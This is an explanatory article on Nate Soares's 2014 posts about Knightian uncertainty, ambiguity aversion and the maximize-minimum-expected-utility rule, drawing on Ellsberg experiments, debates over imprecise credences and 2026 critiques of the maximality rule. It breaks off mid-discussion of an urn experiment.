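# Nate Soares's 2014 posts on Knightian uncertainty and Bayesian reasoning

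## What problem were the posts meant to solve?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. On the standard Bayesian view, the agent gives every relevant claim a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and revises its credences as evidence comes in. It also gives each possible outcome a utility, a measure of how much it values that outcome. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility need not be proportional to money, so a Bayesian can account for the fact that a second billion dollars usually matters less to a person than the first.

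In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished two situations that this view treats alike: risk, where people know the odds, as they do at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where nobody can measure them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2015), in *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty*, describe a long tradition that treats this distinction as fundamental, though they think a Bayesian model can capture it. Economists often call Knightian uncertainty "ambiguity", and a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds "ambiguity aversion". The survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2019) gives the usual example, in which people would rather bet on a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they know than from one whose contents they don't, whatever the winning colour.

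In 2014, Nate Soares, who writes as So8res on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, wrote four linked posts on whether unmeasurable, or Knightian, uncertainty calls for its own decision rule. They grew out of a conversation at a Stanford workshop on logic and rationality with a friend he calls "Sir Percy". Percy refused to put a probability on the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computer simulation, because he had Knightian uncertainty about it. Soares answered that people eventually have to act, and that acting means settling on a credence, even if doing so is uncomfortable. Percy agreed that this was true for anyone who maximizes expected utility, but said he maximized the *minimum* expected utility instead. It had not occurred to Soares that someone might object to expected utility maximization itself, and his objections that day were vague. He worked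 out a fuller reply afterwards in the posts.

The opening post sets out the case for Percy's rule. In the second, Soares argues that Bayesian reasoning can cope with "unknown unknowns". In the third, *Knightian uncertainty: Bayesian agents and the MMEU rule*, he asks whether a Bayesian could share Percy's preferences, and in the last, *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*, he rejects the rule. He stated his conclusion at the start, writing that an agent can be ambiguity-averse but that in humans ambiguity aversion is a bias.

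### The rule

Percy's rule starts from a credence set, the range of probabilities (or set of probability distributions) that an agent will not narrow down further. Call the set C. For each available action a, the agent works out the expected utility of a under every distribution p in C and keeps the lowest figure. It then chooses the action whose lowest figure is highest:

choose a to maximize min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

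Here E_p[u(a)] is the expected utility of a when p gives the probabilities. This is the MMEU rule, for "maximize minimum expected utility". If C holds only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility maximization. The minimum is taken over probabilities, not outcomes, so Percy calculates the expected utility of each bet using the worst odds in his set, rather than assuming that he will lose.

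Soares credits the rule to Gärdenfors and Sahlin's 1982 paper *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it, which are conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent chooses as if it were following the rule. Under one axiom, an agent indifferent between two gambles must like a mixture of the two at least as much as either alone. This taste for hedging matters for Percy's coin. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys this and several other models of beliefs that no single probability distribution can express.

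### Percy's coin toss

A coin has already landed. Percy does not know whether it was weighted, or which way, and will say only that his credence in heads lies somewhere in [0.4, 0.6]. Two bets each cost 50¢ and pay $1.10, one if the coin came up heads and the other if it came up tails.

Let p be the probability of heads. On average, the heads bet is worth 110p − 50 cents and the tails bet is worth 110(1 − p) − 50 cents. Percy's worst case for the heads bet is p = 0.4, where it is worth 44 − 50 = −6 cents. His worst case for the tails bet is p = 0.6, where it is also worth −6 cents. Declining is worth 0 at any p, so Percy declines each bet when it is offered alone. He accepts when both are offered together, because he pays $1.00 and collects $1.10 however the coin landed, a certain gain of 10¢.

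No single credence makes a money maximizer refuse both bets. Such an agent refuses the heads bet only if p is at most 5/11 (about 0.455) and the tails bet only if p is at least 6/11 (about 0.545). At a credence of 0.5, each bet has an expected value of 5¢, so the agent will take either one.

Soares first responded that he would end up richer than Percy. Percy replied that this is true only if someone can offer a bet and then retract it, because when both bets are available, he takes both and gains the same 10¢ as the Bayesian. He thought retraction was a somewhat unreasonable condition. Soares thought it was quite ordinary, since many of life's opportunities pass before the offsetting one arrives. Percy also said that he does better in the worst case. This is true in the sense his rule uses, since his worst case is 0, while the worst case for anyone who accepts a single bet is −6¢.

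### An urn and three tennis matches

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem suggests that Percy is not the only one who thinks this way. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In Soares's version, people choose between bets 1a and 1b on one urn, then between 2a and 2b on a second urn of the same description. All four bets pay the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
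|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1b | black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| 2a | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 2b | black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If winning has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, expected utility is the chance of winning. An MMEU agent who takes every mix of black and yellow seriously compares the figures in the last column and picks 1a and 2b, as most people do. A Bayesian with no reason to expect more black than yellow is indifferent in both choices. No other credence would make a Bayesian prefer both 1a and 2b, as long as they think the same of both urns. They would have to think black less likely than red to prefer 1a, but more likely than red to prefer 2b, since yellow wins under both 2a and 2b.

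Gärdenfors and Sahlin argued from an example about betting on tennis. In Soares's retelling, a bettor faces a balanced match between players she knows are evenly matched, a mysterious match between players she knows nothing about, and an unbalanced match in which one player would beat the other 99 times in 100, though she has no idea which. A Bayesian has a credence of 0.5 in either player in every match, and so is indifferent between even-money bets on the three. People tend to prefer the balanced match, and the MMEU rule produces that preference. For a $1 bet on the balanced match, the credence set contains only 0.5, so the minimum expected value is zero. For the unbalanced match, the set contains 0.01 and 0.99, and the minimum is a loss of 98¢. For the mysterious match, the minimum depends on how wide the bettor's set is. A range from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, gives a loss of 60¢.

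On this view the bettor makes no mistake. She assigns a probability of 0.5 in both matches, but she has good information about the players in the balanced match and none about those in the mysterious match, and she may reasonably care about the difference. If decision theory is supposed to idealize how people want to choose, it should allow for that. But Soares found the coin toss most alarming, because Percy knew exactly what he was giving up, his reasoning had no obvious flaw, and no credence in heads would reproduce his choices.

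### Explanations without the rule

Soares then gives four reasons people might choose in these ways, either while still maximizing expected utility or because a familiar bias keeps them from doing so.

People are suspicious of bets, often rightly. If a cheerful bookie offers even money on Zara in the unbalanced match, the bookie may well know which player is better, and the offer is itself evidence that Zara is the worse one. A Bayesian lowers her credence in Zara and declines. The urns yield to the same reasoning. Someone who fills them so as to pay out as little as possible will put no black balls in the first and no yellow balls in the second, and a Bayesian who expects this picks 1a and 2b. (It matters that there are two urns. With a single urn, filled once, a shortage of black balls would favour 1a but count against 2b.)

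Risk aversion is another possible explanation. Most people would take a sure $1 billion over an even chance of $10 billion, because the larger sum is much less than ten times as good. Soares suspects that most apparent ambiguity aversion in ordinary life is risk aversion. But risk aversion cannot explain the urn, where every bet has the same two outcomes, so the shape of the utility curve cannot make one bet better than another. It also explains little in Percy's case, because only 50¢ is at stake. Golman, Loewenstein and Gurney (2018) point out in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* that the curvature of utility is modest at low stakes.

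Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, explains the coin bets better. At a credence of 0.5, each bet is an even chance of losing 50¢ or gaining 60¢. Anyone who weighs losses more than 1.2 times as heavily as gains will refuse each bet alone but accept them as a pair, because together they cannot lose money. Soares's own example is tennis, where someone who backs the wrong player in the unbalanced match finds out early and watches the rest with a sinking feeling. A Bayesian can count that feeling against the bet, though Soares regards it as a bias to reduce. However, loss aversion would also make people refuse the same bets on a coin they knew to be fair, and Ellsberg's bets involve no losses.

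Finally, Soares describes what he calls possibility compression. A Bayesian spectator expects a close contest at the balanced match and a rout at the unbalanced one. These forecasts are very different, and they both reduce to a probability of 0.5 for each player only when someone asks for a bet on who wins. The difference explains why the matches feel different and why people feel that a Bayesian has missed something, but it gives them no reason to prefer one bet to another.

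Writers since Soares have proposed other explanations of ambiguity aversion. Golman and colleagues trace it to the discomfort of thinking about missing information, which would apply even where there is nothing to lose. Bradley (2015) proposes that chances have diminishing marginal utility, so that going from no chance of a prize to a one-third chance is worth more than going from one third to two thirds. On that assumption, a known one-third chance is worth more than an even gamble between no chance and a two-thirds chance, and both of Ellsberg's choices follow. Bradley holds that this is compatible with Bayesian decision theory, although it departs from the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which the value of a chance at a prize is proportional to its probability.

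### How much ambiguity aversion is there?

Suspicion is the only one of Soares's four explanations that accounts for the urn, so it matters a good deal how people choose when they trust the experimenter. Experiments usually find that most of them avoid the unknown odds, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call this aversion ubiquitous in the real world. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, also expected to find plenty of it.

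They replaced the urn with a deck holding a known share of red cards and an unknown mix of black and white. By varying the share of red, they found two switching points for each subject. At the first, r1, the subject is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. At the second, r2, the subject is indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white". For a Bayesian, r1 = r2, and both equal 1/3 if the Bayesian finds black and white equally likely. An MMEU agent who takes every mix seriously has r1 = 0, since there might be no black cards, and r2 = 1/2.

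The experimenters took care to allay suspicion. They counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of the subjects, ran them through a shuffling machine and had a subject turn over the third card from the top. They explained that a computer would select two of each subject's 24 choices to play for money in the same way. They ran the first version at Harvard, where subjects left with $22 on average. They reworded the bets for a second version at University College London. For a third, they removed some of the choices that a very sophisticated subject could have combined to cancel out the ambiguity.

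About a third of the observations fell close to r1 = r2 = 1/3, in a region covering 4 of the 64 cells into which the design sorted them. MMEU with the widest possible credence set predicts a gap of 0.5 between r2 and r1, but the average gap was 0.011. A defender of the rule can shrink the set. An MMEU agent who put black at roughly 49 to 51 percent of the unknown cards would show about that gap, but would be hard to tell apart from a Bayesian. Individual scores varied widely, from −0.41 to 0.46. In the model that fitted best, subjects start with roughly equal credences and depart from them at random, somewhat more often towards ambiguity aversion than away from it. A model with no ambiguity aversion was rejected at the 10% significance level but not at 5%.

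Other experiments commonly report ambiguity aversion at rates of 60 to 70 percent. Binmore and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found so little. They had reduced suspicion, and they counted subjects as averse only if they showed it in two related comparisons. Judging by their own numbers, the stricter criterion probably explains most of the difference. On r1 alone, 53, 68 and 73 percent of observations in the three versions count as strongly ambiguity-averse. The 53 percent is weak evidence of aversion, since a neutral subject who breaks ties at random would be counted as averse half the time. But the other two figures match or exceed the usual rates, even though the subjects had watched the experimenter count the cards and so had less reason to be suspicious.

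Other experiments provide better evidence for suspicion. Binmore and colleagues cite one by Briony Pulford, who found significantly more ambiguity aversion after drawing subjects' attention to the possibility of deceit. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, observes that in a typical Ellsberg experiment someone else knows the odds and the subject doesn't, and that it is sensible to avoid betting against better-informed people. When the paper's experiment removed that asymmetry but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the *ambiguous* bet. That preference is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of unknown odds, though it is also not quite the indifference expected of a neutral Bayesian.

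Economists had argued over the same explanation before Soares. In 2009 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested that Ellsberg's choices come from misapplied heuristics. On their account, subjects wrongly expect the experimenter to work against them, and so play as they would in a zero-sum game. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that experimenters had confirmed Ellsberg's observations across several countries, age groups and backgrounds. He found it hard to believe that the vast majority of their subjects were misapplying a heuristic or, worse, were paranoid. He added that some recent experiments, including one by John Hey, Gianna Lotito and Anna Maffioletti, had tried to control for the problem.

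I think the breadth of the evidence is no obstacle to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, because a rule of thumb that nearly everyone shares would produce the same choices nearly everywhere. The controlled experiments are a more serious challenge to their view, but their results are mixed. Binmore and colleagues handled the cards openly, an approach modelled on the work of Hey and his coauthors, and found only modest ambiguity aversion.

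Soares accepted that some ambiguity aversion remains after accounting for suspicion and the known biases, and he was willing to call the remainder irrational, or perhaps a useful counterweight to overconfident planning. But Percy claimed to have no mistaken beliefs and to prefer known odds as a matter of taste, and Soares could not dismiss the possibility of such an agent in the same way.

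## Can Bayesian reasoning handle uncertainty that seems unmeasurable?

Percy's rule concerns choice, but people who invoke Knightian uncertainty usually start by claiming that no probability can express some of what we don't know. In his second post, Soares argued that "Knightian uncertainty" covers several different states, all of which reflect the ordinary limits of a bounded reasoner, an agent that cannot consider every hypothesis or compute its credences exactly. He discussed two at length: failures of prediction, in which the right hypothesis never comes to mind, and failures of introspection, in which people cannot turn their intuitions into a precise number.

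### Hypotheses nobody thought of

People who expect "black swans", unforeseen events with very large effects, often say that they have Knightian uncertainty about the future. A common example is personal computing, which very few people in the 1940s foresaw. Soares agrees that such events wreck forecasts, but he thinks the problem is the forecaster's list of hypotheses.

Soares compares people with a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal agent that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. It gives shorter programs more weight (roughly 2^−n for a program n bits long) and discards any program whose output conflicts with its observations. If the universe is computable, some program generates it, and the inductor gives that program positive weight from the start. Its initial credences may fit its world badly, and it may give little weight to a world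 so complicated, but it cannot overlook a hypothesis that its evidence makes likely.

No real computer could carry out this procedure, and people don't come close to doing so. Soares doubts that we can come up with even the ten most likely hypotheses, however long we brainstorm. He thinks black swans look obvious in hindsight largely because the evidence already supported them and we just hadn't thought of them.

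A bounded reasoner who knows this can give a high credence to "something I haven't thought of", put a high value on new information, and expect its credences to change a lot. Soares's example is the claim that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease 70 years from now. Suppose his credence is 50%. If he expects most black swans to help the search for a cure, he raises his credence. If he expects most to hinder the search, he lowers his credence. If he can't tell, he stays at 50% but expects to hold a very different credence in 35 years.

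Soares can consistently hold a credence of 50% while expecting to move to either 20% or 80%. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by the probability of each. If the two moves are equally likely, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the move to 80% had a 70% chance, the average would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and Soares should already be at 62%. He can expect his credence to change a lot, as long as he doesn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

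The expected swing also affects what he should do now. Suppose someone whose utility is proportional to money can pay $45 for a share that pays $100 if there is a cure. At a credence of 50%, buying it gains $5 on average. But if the offer will still be open after the credence has moved, waiting gains $17.50 on average, because at 80% the share is worth $35 more than it costs, and at 20% the buyer declines. Someone whose credence was sure to stay at 50% would gain nothing by waiting. So a Bayesian can put off a decision, or turn down a bet that looks favourable, without any special kind of uncertainty.

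The weakest step in the argument is from "I can't tell" to "no adjustment". Suppose Soares gives 60% to futures he can describe, in which a cure has a 50% chance, and 40% to futures he hasn't thought of. If q is the probability of a cure in the futures he hasn't thought of, his overall credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4q. This is 50% if q is 0.5, but it ranges from 38% to 62% if q could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Setting q at 0.5 is sensible for someone who knows nothing about those futures, but less obviously right for someone who has reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them.

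### Numbers nobody can give

If asked the age of a Tyrannosaurus skeleton, Soares would say between 66 and 67 million years. He would be uncomfortable naming the millennium and would find it strange to be asked for the year. Our intuitions shift with mood and with the wording of a question, and even a brain that weighed the evidence perfectly might be unable to report the result as a number. Soares says anyone who likes can call this Knightian uncertainty about when the animal lived.

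But sometimes we need more precision than we have. Soares imagines a game in which Omega, a stock all-powerful being in decision theory, makes the world's survival depend on which minute a player names. The best choice is the minute by which the player thinks it 50% likely that the dinosaur had hatched. Soares admits that the scenario is ridiculous, but the player should still choose as well as they can. On the classical Bayesian view, they work out as much as possible about which credences they should have, then take the mean, though for a human this process will also be vague. Soares concludes that people have to "cash out" their uncertainty when they act.

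This runs together three claims. One is that people must act, where waiting and gathering information count as actions, and nobody disputes it.

Another is that a credence can describe what people do. Someone who pays $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains acts, in this one choice, like a person whose credence in rain is anywhere from 45% to 100%. A longer series of choices may narrow this down to one credence, or it may fit none, like Percy's refusals in the coin toss. A theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage guarantees a fit for anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. But one of these axioms is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, and people who suspend judgment reject this requirement. DiGiovanni (2025) also observes in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the probabilities that fit an agent's choices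 need not be the agent's beliefs.

Soares needs the further claim that people *ought* to hold the credence their choice suggests. The Omega game gives no reason to accept this claim, because a player who names a minute at gunpoint reveals only which minute they would name when forced to choose.

### Evidence that does not single out a number

Many defenders of imprecise credences think the problem lies in the evidence, not the reasoner. Elga (2010) illustrates their view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, although he rejects it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? There is little reason to choose 18%, 54% or 91%, and a bigger brain or a faster computer would not help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Neither of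 Soares's two limits covers this case.

DiGiovanni replies to Soares along these lines. His main example, which Nicolas Macé wrote, is someone trying to work out whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of human extinction and comparable catastrophes. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it could come too early to teach researchers much about dangerous systems, or bind only the more careful developers. After a lot of thought, this person can't say that the arguments on either side are stronger, but they don't seem equally strong either. If forced to guess, the person would say a pause lowers the risk, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

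Soares could describe this as a credence near 50% that is likely to change. DiGiovanni thinks suspended judgment is different, and he has a test to tell them apart. Suppose the person gives some weight to the number of signatures on an open letter calling for a pause, and that number rises from about 34,000 to 40,000. Someone who had been at exactly 50% should now lean towards the pause, but someone who had suspended judgment need not.

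*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) describes an agent whose credence that a pause lowers the risk is the range [0.45, 0.65]. If the new signatures are 1.02 times as likely when a pause lowers the risk as when it doesn't, a single credence of 0.5 would rise to about 0.505. The agent's range becomes roughly [0.455, 0.654], which still includes 0.5. The agent has updated every distribution in its credence set on the evidence, but still has no view on whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk or not.

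To choose with a credence set, DiGiovanni starts from the maximality rule. It tells an agent to prefer action a to action b if and only if a has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set C:

a is preferred to b if and only if E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(b)] for every p in C

In this example, campaigning has a utility of 1 if a pause lowers the risk and −1 if it doesn't, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. The expected utility of campaigning is therefore 2p − 1, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 across the set. Neither action has the higher expected utility for every probability in the set, so under maximality the agent may do either. Under the MMEU rule, the agent would do nothing, because the lowest expected utility of campaigning is below zero. Maximality isn't biased towards the worst case in this way, but it often doesn't settle which action to take.

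DiGiovanni uses this openness to answer the argument from forced choice. An agent who cannot rank two actions by their total consequences can still pick one for other reasons, such as a duty not to take part in an ongoing wrong, or the value of thinking harder about how to decide. This answer works best for people who care about several kinds of thing. In the Omega game only the survival of the world matters, so a player with a credence set may have to pick a minute somewhat arbitrarily. Even then, the choice would not show that the player holds, or ought to hold, the beliefs it suggests.

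Soares recommends averaging over the set, but this requires weights, and DiGiovanni doubts that there is a good source for them. Intuition tends to raise the original problem again, since intuitions about how to weigh the considerations also conflict. He is willing to grant that the answer a person would give at gunpoint is better than other precise answers, but that doesn't make it better than an imprecise one. Equal weights give different results depending on how one describes the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 in length. The probability that a cube's side is at most 1/2 is 1/2 if we spread our credence evenly over length, 1/4 if over the area of a face, and 1/8 if over volume.

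There is also empirical evidence in favor of precise probabilities. The best geopolitical forecasters give them and do much better than chance, and Lewis, whom DiGiovanni cites, argues that this record supports trusting similar guesses about which actions do good. DiGiovanni answers that an imprecise forecast is not a precise one picked at random, so beating chance does not show that precision helped. The record also does not show how well such skill carries over to the distant future. These are fair points, but they are weaker for questions like the ones the forecasters have answered, where a person who declined to give a number would seem to be discarding useful information.

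### Elga's two bets

Elga argues for precise credences without relying on forecasting. Let H be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose an agent cares only about money, with utility proportional to dollars. The agent knows in advance that they will be offered two bets, one immediately after the other, and that their opinion about H will not change in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at credence p |
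|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 | 5 |

An agent with a precise credence p takes Bet A if p is below 0.6 and Bet B if p is above 0.4, so they always take at least one. If the agent instead has a range of [0.1, 0.8], Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If they apply maximality to each bet separately, they may refuse both and give up the certain $5 from taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, but says he has no further argument for that premise. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts the refusals as a consequence of his own theory.

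Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but doesn't make imprecise credences pointless. One rule would have the agent bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. They would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, but evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% also seems too vague to support that price. Under another rule, refusing Bet A would narrow the agent's range to [0.6, 0.8], so they would accept Bet B. But on that proposal, putting on a poncho would make people more confident that it will rain.

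Having the agent choose a plan for both bets is more promising. Refusing both is $5 worse than accepting both whatever the probability of H, so maximality rules out refusing both. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused Bet A and now faces Bet B, her possible gains and losses are the same as if nobody had offered her Bet A. Elga asks how rationality could require her to accept Bet B in one case and not in the other. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of "resolute choice" disagree, holding that it can be rational to stick to a plan even when it no longer serves one's desires. DiGiovanni also maintains that agents with imprecise beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their preferences.

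Elga counts the MMEU rule among those that allow the double refusal. That is right if the agent takes each bet separately, but not if they look ahead. An MMEU agent who has accepted Bet A will also accept Bet B, because this guarantees $5, while stopping at Bet A has a worst case of −$5. If they refuse Bet A, they will refuse Bet B too and get nothing. An agent who foresees this accepts both. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, notes that the rule avoids Elga's objection, but she finds it unattractive for other reasons, including that it sometimes makes agents turn down free information.

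Elga's bets show that anyone who uses maximality must either explain why a past choice should restrict a later one or accept that a rational agent may turn down free money. They do not refute every way of choosing with a credence set.

### Are ranges any less arbitrary?

Carr's own argument challenges the motivation for imprecise credences. If no evidence about the stranger's bag could justify a credence of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see what could justify [0.2, 0.8] rather than [0.2, 0.80001]. A defender of imprecise credences might allow both ranges, but a Bayesian can likewise allow several precise credences. Another option is to use [0, 1] whenever we don't know the objective chances, but that would leave us with no opinion about almost everything. A third is to give some probabilities in the range more weight than others, so that the range has no sharp edges. Carr replies that a Bayesian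 already has such weights, namely credences about which credences the evidence supports. In her view, people with unclear evidence should have precise credences and be unsure whether they are the right ones.

Precise credences can express the difference between not knowing a coin's bias and knowing that the coin is fair. Someone who spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias has a credence of 50% in heads, and so does someone who knows that the coin is fair. After three heads in a row, the first person moves to 80% and the second stays at 50%. The philosopher James Joyce complains that the even spread also commits the first person to a probability of exactly 17/101 for fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. It is doubtful that anyone knows enough about the coin to say that the die is the worse bet. Carr answers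 that a person can have that credence and still doubt that the evidence justifies it.

She also argues that unclear evidence does not call for an unclear state of mind. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but I am not obliged to pay you in some indeterminate way.

DiGiovanni grants that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary and thinks our real beliefs are too vague for any exact model. He claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a point. Carr gives good reason to doubt that this is much of an advantage. But she deliberately does not say which precise credence anyone should have about the stranger's bag, so a person who follows her advice still can't give a reason for choosing one number over another.

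### The 2026 critiques

DiGiovanni went on to argue that the aim of doing the most good for everyone, impartially, gives people no justification for preferring any action to any other, because they are unaware of so many of the possible consequences. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good effectively, held a competition for critiques of this argument, which drew 76 essays according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), *Results*. The two prizewinning essays most relevant to the dispute with Soares focus on maximality.

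The rule's permissiveness was already a familiar worry. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) had argued that the rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists defend. In one of his examples, giving people bednets against malaria may increase population growth, which affects natural resources, wild animals, innovation and perhaps the long-run future. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour granting wishes to sick children instead, so maximality allows either. DiGiovanni attributes the permissiveness to the size of the goal. He says the rule gives sensible results for everyday aims, since no plausible probability distribution favours wandering blindly into the road.

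Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that maximality is too sensitive to where the credence set ends. With a range of [0.49, 0.65], the campaigner may choose either option, but with [0.51, 0.65], they must prefer campaigning. Nobody thinks the evidence can settle the endpoint this precisely. The midpoint only moves from 0.57 to 0.58, and Vinding would prefer a rule whose verdicts change that gradually. This is a weakness in maximality, given that DiGiovanni himself regards the endpoints as vague. But a midpoint rule is open to Elga's complaint that it turns a vague range into exact betting odds.

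The winning essay, Thornley (2026), *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise credences for the sake of argument and tries to get more guidance out of them. An agent who can't rank its options in pairs can sometimes still rule one out. Suppose its credence in heads is [0.3, 0.7], and it can choose a free bet that pays $10 on heads, a free bet that pays $10 on tails, or a sure $4. Neither bet beats the $4 at every credence in that range, since each could be worth as little as $3 on average. But tossing a separate fair coin to choose between the bets is worth $5 on average at every credence, so the agent shouldn't take the $4.

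In practice it is hard to tell which actions are like taking the sure $4. Thornley proposed a test that compares an action with its close variants, but conceded in the comments that the test doesn't work. The difficulty appears if the sure payment is raised to $5. Taking the $5 is then never the only best option, yet no mixture of the two bets improves on it.

The judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence either way, because the judges were DiGiovanni himself, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, whose earlier writing with DiGiovanni contributed to the 2025 post. Clifton called Thornley's argument "really neat", but he thought that being best under a single distribution was too weak a reason to override other moral views.

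These criticisms make maximality harder to defend, but they don't fix Soares's forced-choice argument. A person can reject maximality without accepting that every choice reveals a credence they ought to hold. To establish that stronger claim, Soares would need something like Elga's premise about the refused $5, which his second post doesn't contain. He was right that unknown unknowns are compatible with a precise credence, and that neither of the limits he describes requires a new kind of probability. But he also wrote that a bounded Bayesian shows all the behaviour that advocates of Knightian uncertainty recommend. The open letter is a counterexample, because a few thousand signatures must decide the matter for someone at exactly 50% who has to choose now, but needn't for someone who has suspended judgment.

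## Why does Soares reject the MMEU rule?

In his third post, Soares describes two Bayesian agents who choose exactly as Percy does in the coin toss. Percy's choices are therefore not a problem for the Bayesian framework, even though no single credence in heads fits them. In the last post, *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that nobody should want to be like either agent, and that the MMEU rule is bad for the same reasons.

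### Perry and Caul

Paranoid Perry has a range of [0.4, 0.6] for heads and believes that nature works against it by picking a weighting in that range after seeing which bet Perry takes. If Perry bets on heads, nature picks the coin that lands heads 40% of the time, and if Perry bets on tails, nature picks the 60% coin. Perry therefore expects to lose 6¢ on average if it takes either bet alone, but to gain 10¢ if it takes both, whatever nature does. So Perry refuses each bet alone and accepts the pair, while maximizing expected utility. The argument that no credence fits these choices assumes that the chance of heads is the same whichever bet one takes, which Perry doesn't believe.

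Cautious Caul believes that a world exists for every weighting between 40% and 60%, with a copy of Caul in each, and it cares only about the copy facing the worst odds. If Caul bets on heads, that is the copy in the 40% world, and if it bets on tails, the copy in the 60% world. Either copy expects to lose 6¢, so Caul refuses each bet on its own. If it takes both bets together, every copy gains 10¢, so it accepts the pair. Caul seems to be using the MMEU rule only if we measure its utility in dollars. It actually values the expected dollars of its worst-placed copy, and it maximizes that in the ordinary way.

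Both agents behave oddly at the unbalanced tennis match, where the better player wins 99 times in 100. Suppose a bookie offers 2:1 odds on either player. A Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 expects to make 50¢ on a $1 bet. Perry and Caul decline the bet because they value it as though their player had a 1% chance of winning, which makes it worth −97¢. Perry explains that whichever player it backs will turn out to be the worse one. It isn't sure how nature arranges this, but suggests that nature can change the past or that the bookie has simulated Perry to find out whom it would pick. Both agents would accept a $1 bet at 100:1, which is worth 1¢ even on the worse player.

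Soares concludes that a Bayesian can have Percy's preferences, so the coin toss doesn't show that we need a broader theory of rational choice. But he also concludes that Perry and Caul are mad, even if they are consistent. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who gave the axioms for the MMEU rule, agree that an agent can be both. In *Rationality of Belief*, they and Andrew Postlewaite describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes's rule and infers that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He may satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but he is delusional. Perry is just as certain that nature is hostile, so no run of good luck will change that belief.

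Soares says his rejection of the rule will follow from his rejection of these two agents. This is too quick, because Percy can choose as Perry does without believing what Perry believes. Percy doesn't know the odds and prefers not to rely on a guess. He doesn't think anyone will reweight a coin that has already landed, or that he has copies in other worlds. Soares says that treating Knightian uncertainty differently means acting as if it were in the world rather than in one's head, but a person can act as if something were true without believing it. To show that Percy is making a mistake, Soares needs objections to the choices themselves.

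### When nobody is setting the odds

One of Soares's objections is that a Bayesian can be as defensive as Perry when there is a reason to be. If a bookie scans the players' brains and comes back two days later with bets that look attractive, Soares will turn them down too. But he stops being defensive when the bookie leaves, while Perry goes on refusing good bets forever.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, make a similar argument about economic models. They point out that an ambiguity-averse person behaves exactly like someone playing against an opponent who can manipulate the odds. If such an opponent exists, Al-Najjar and Weinstein would rather include it in the model than attribute the caution to the person's tastes. If there is no opponent, they regard the caution as a mistake.

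In *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, Dominiak and Duersch (2015) tested whether people respond to who is setting the odds. They had some subjects fill urns and others bet on them. Each urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow, in whatever mix the filler chose, and each of Ellsberg's bets paid €4. In the malevolent version, the filler started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In the benevolent version, the filler earned the same as the bettor. In the standard version, the experimenters filled the urn and didn't explain how.

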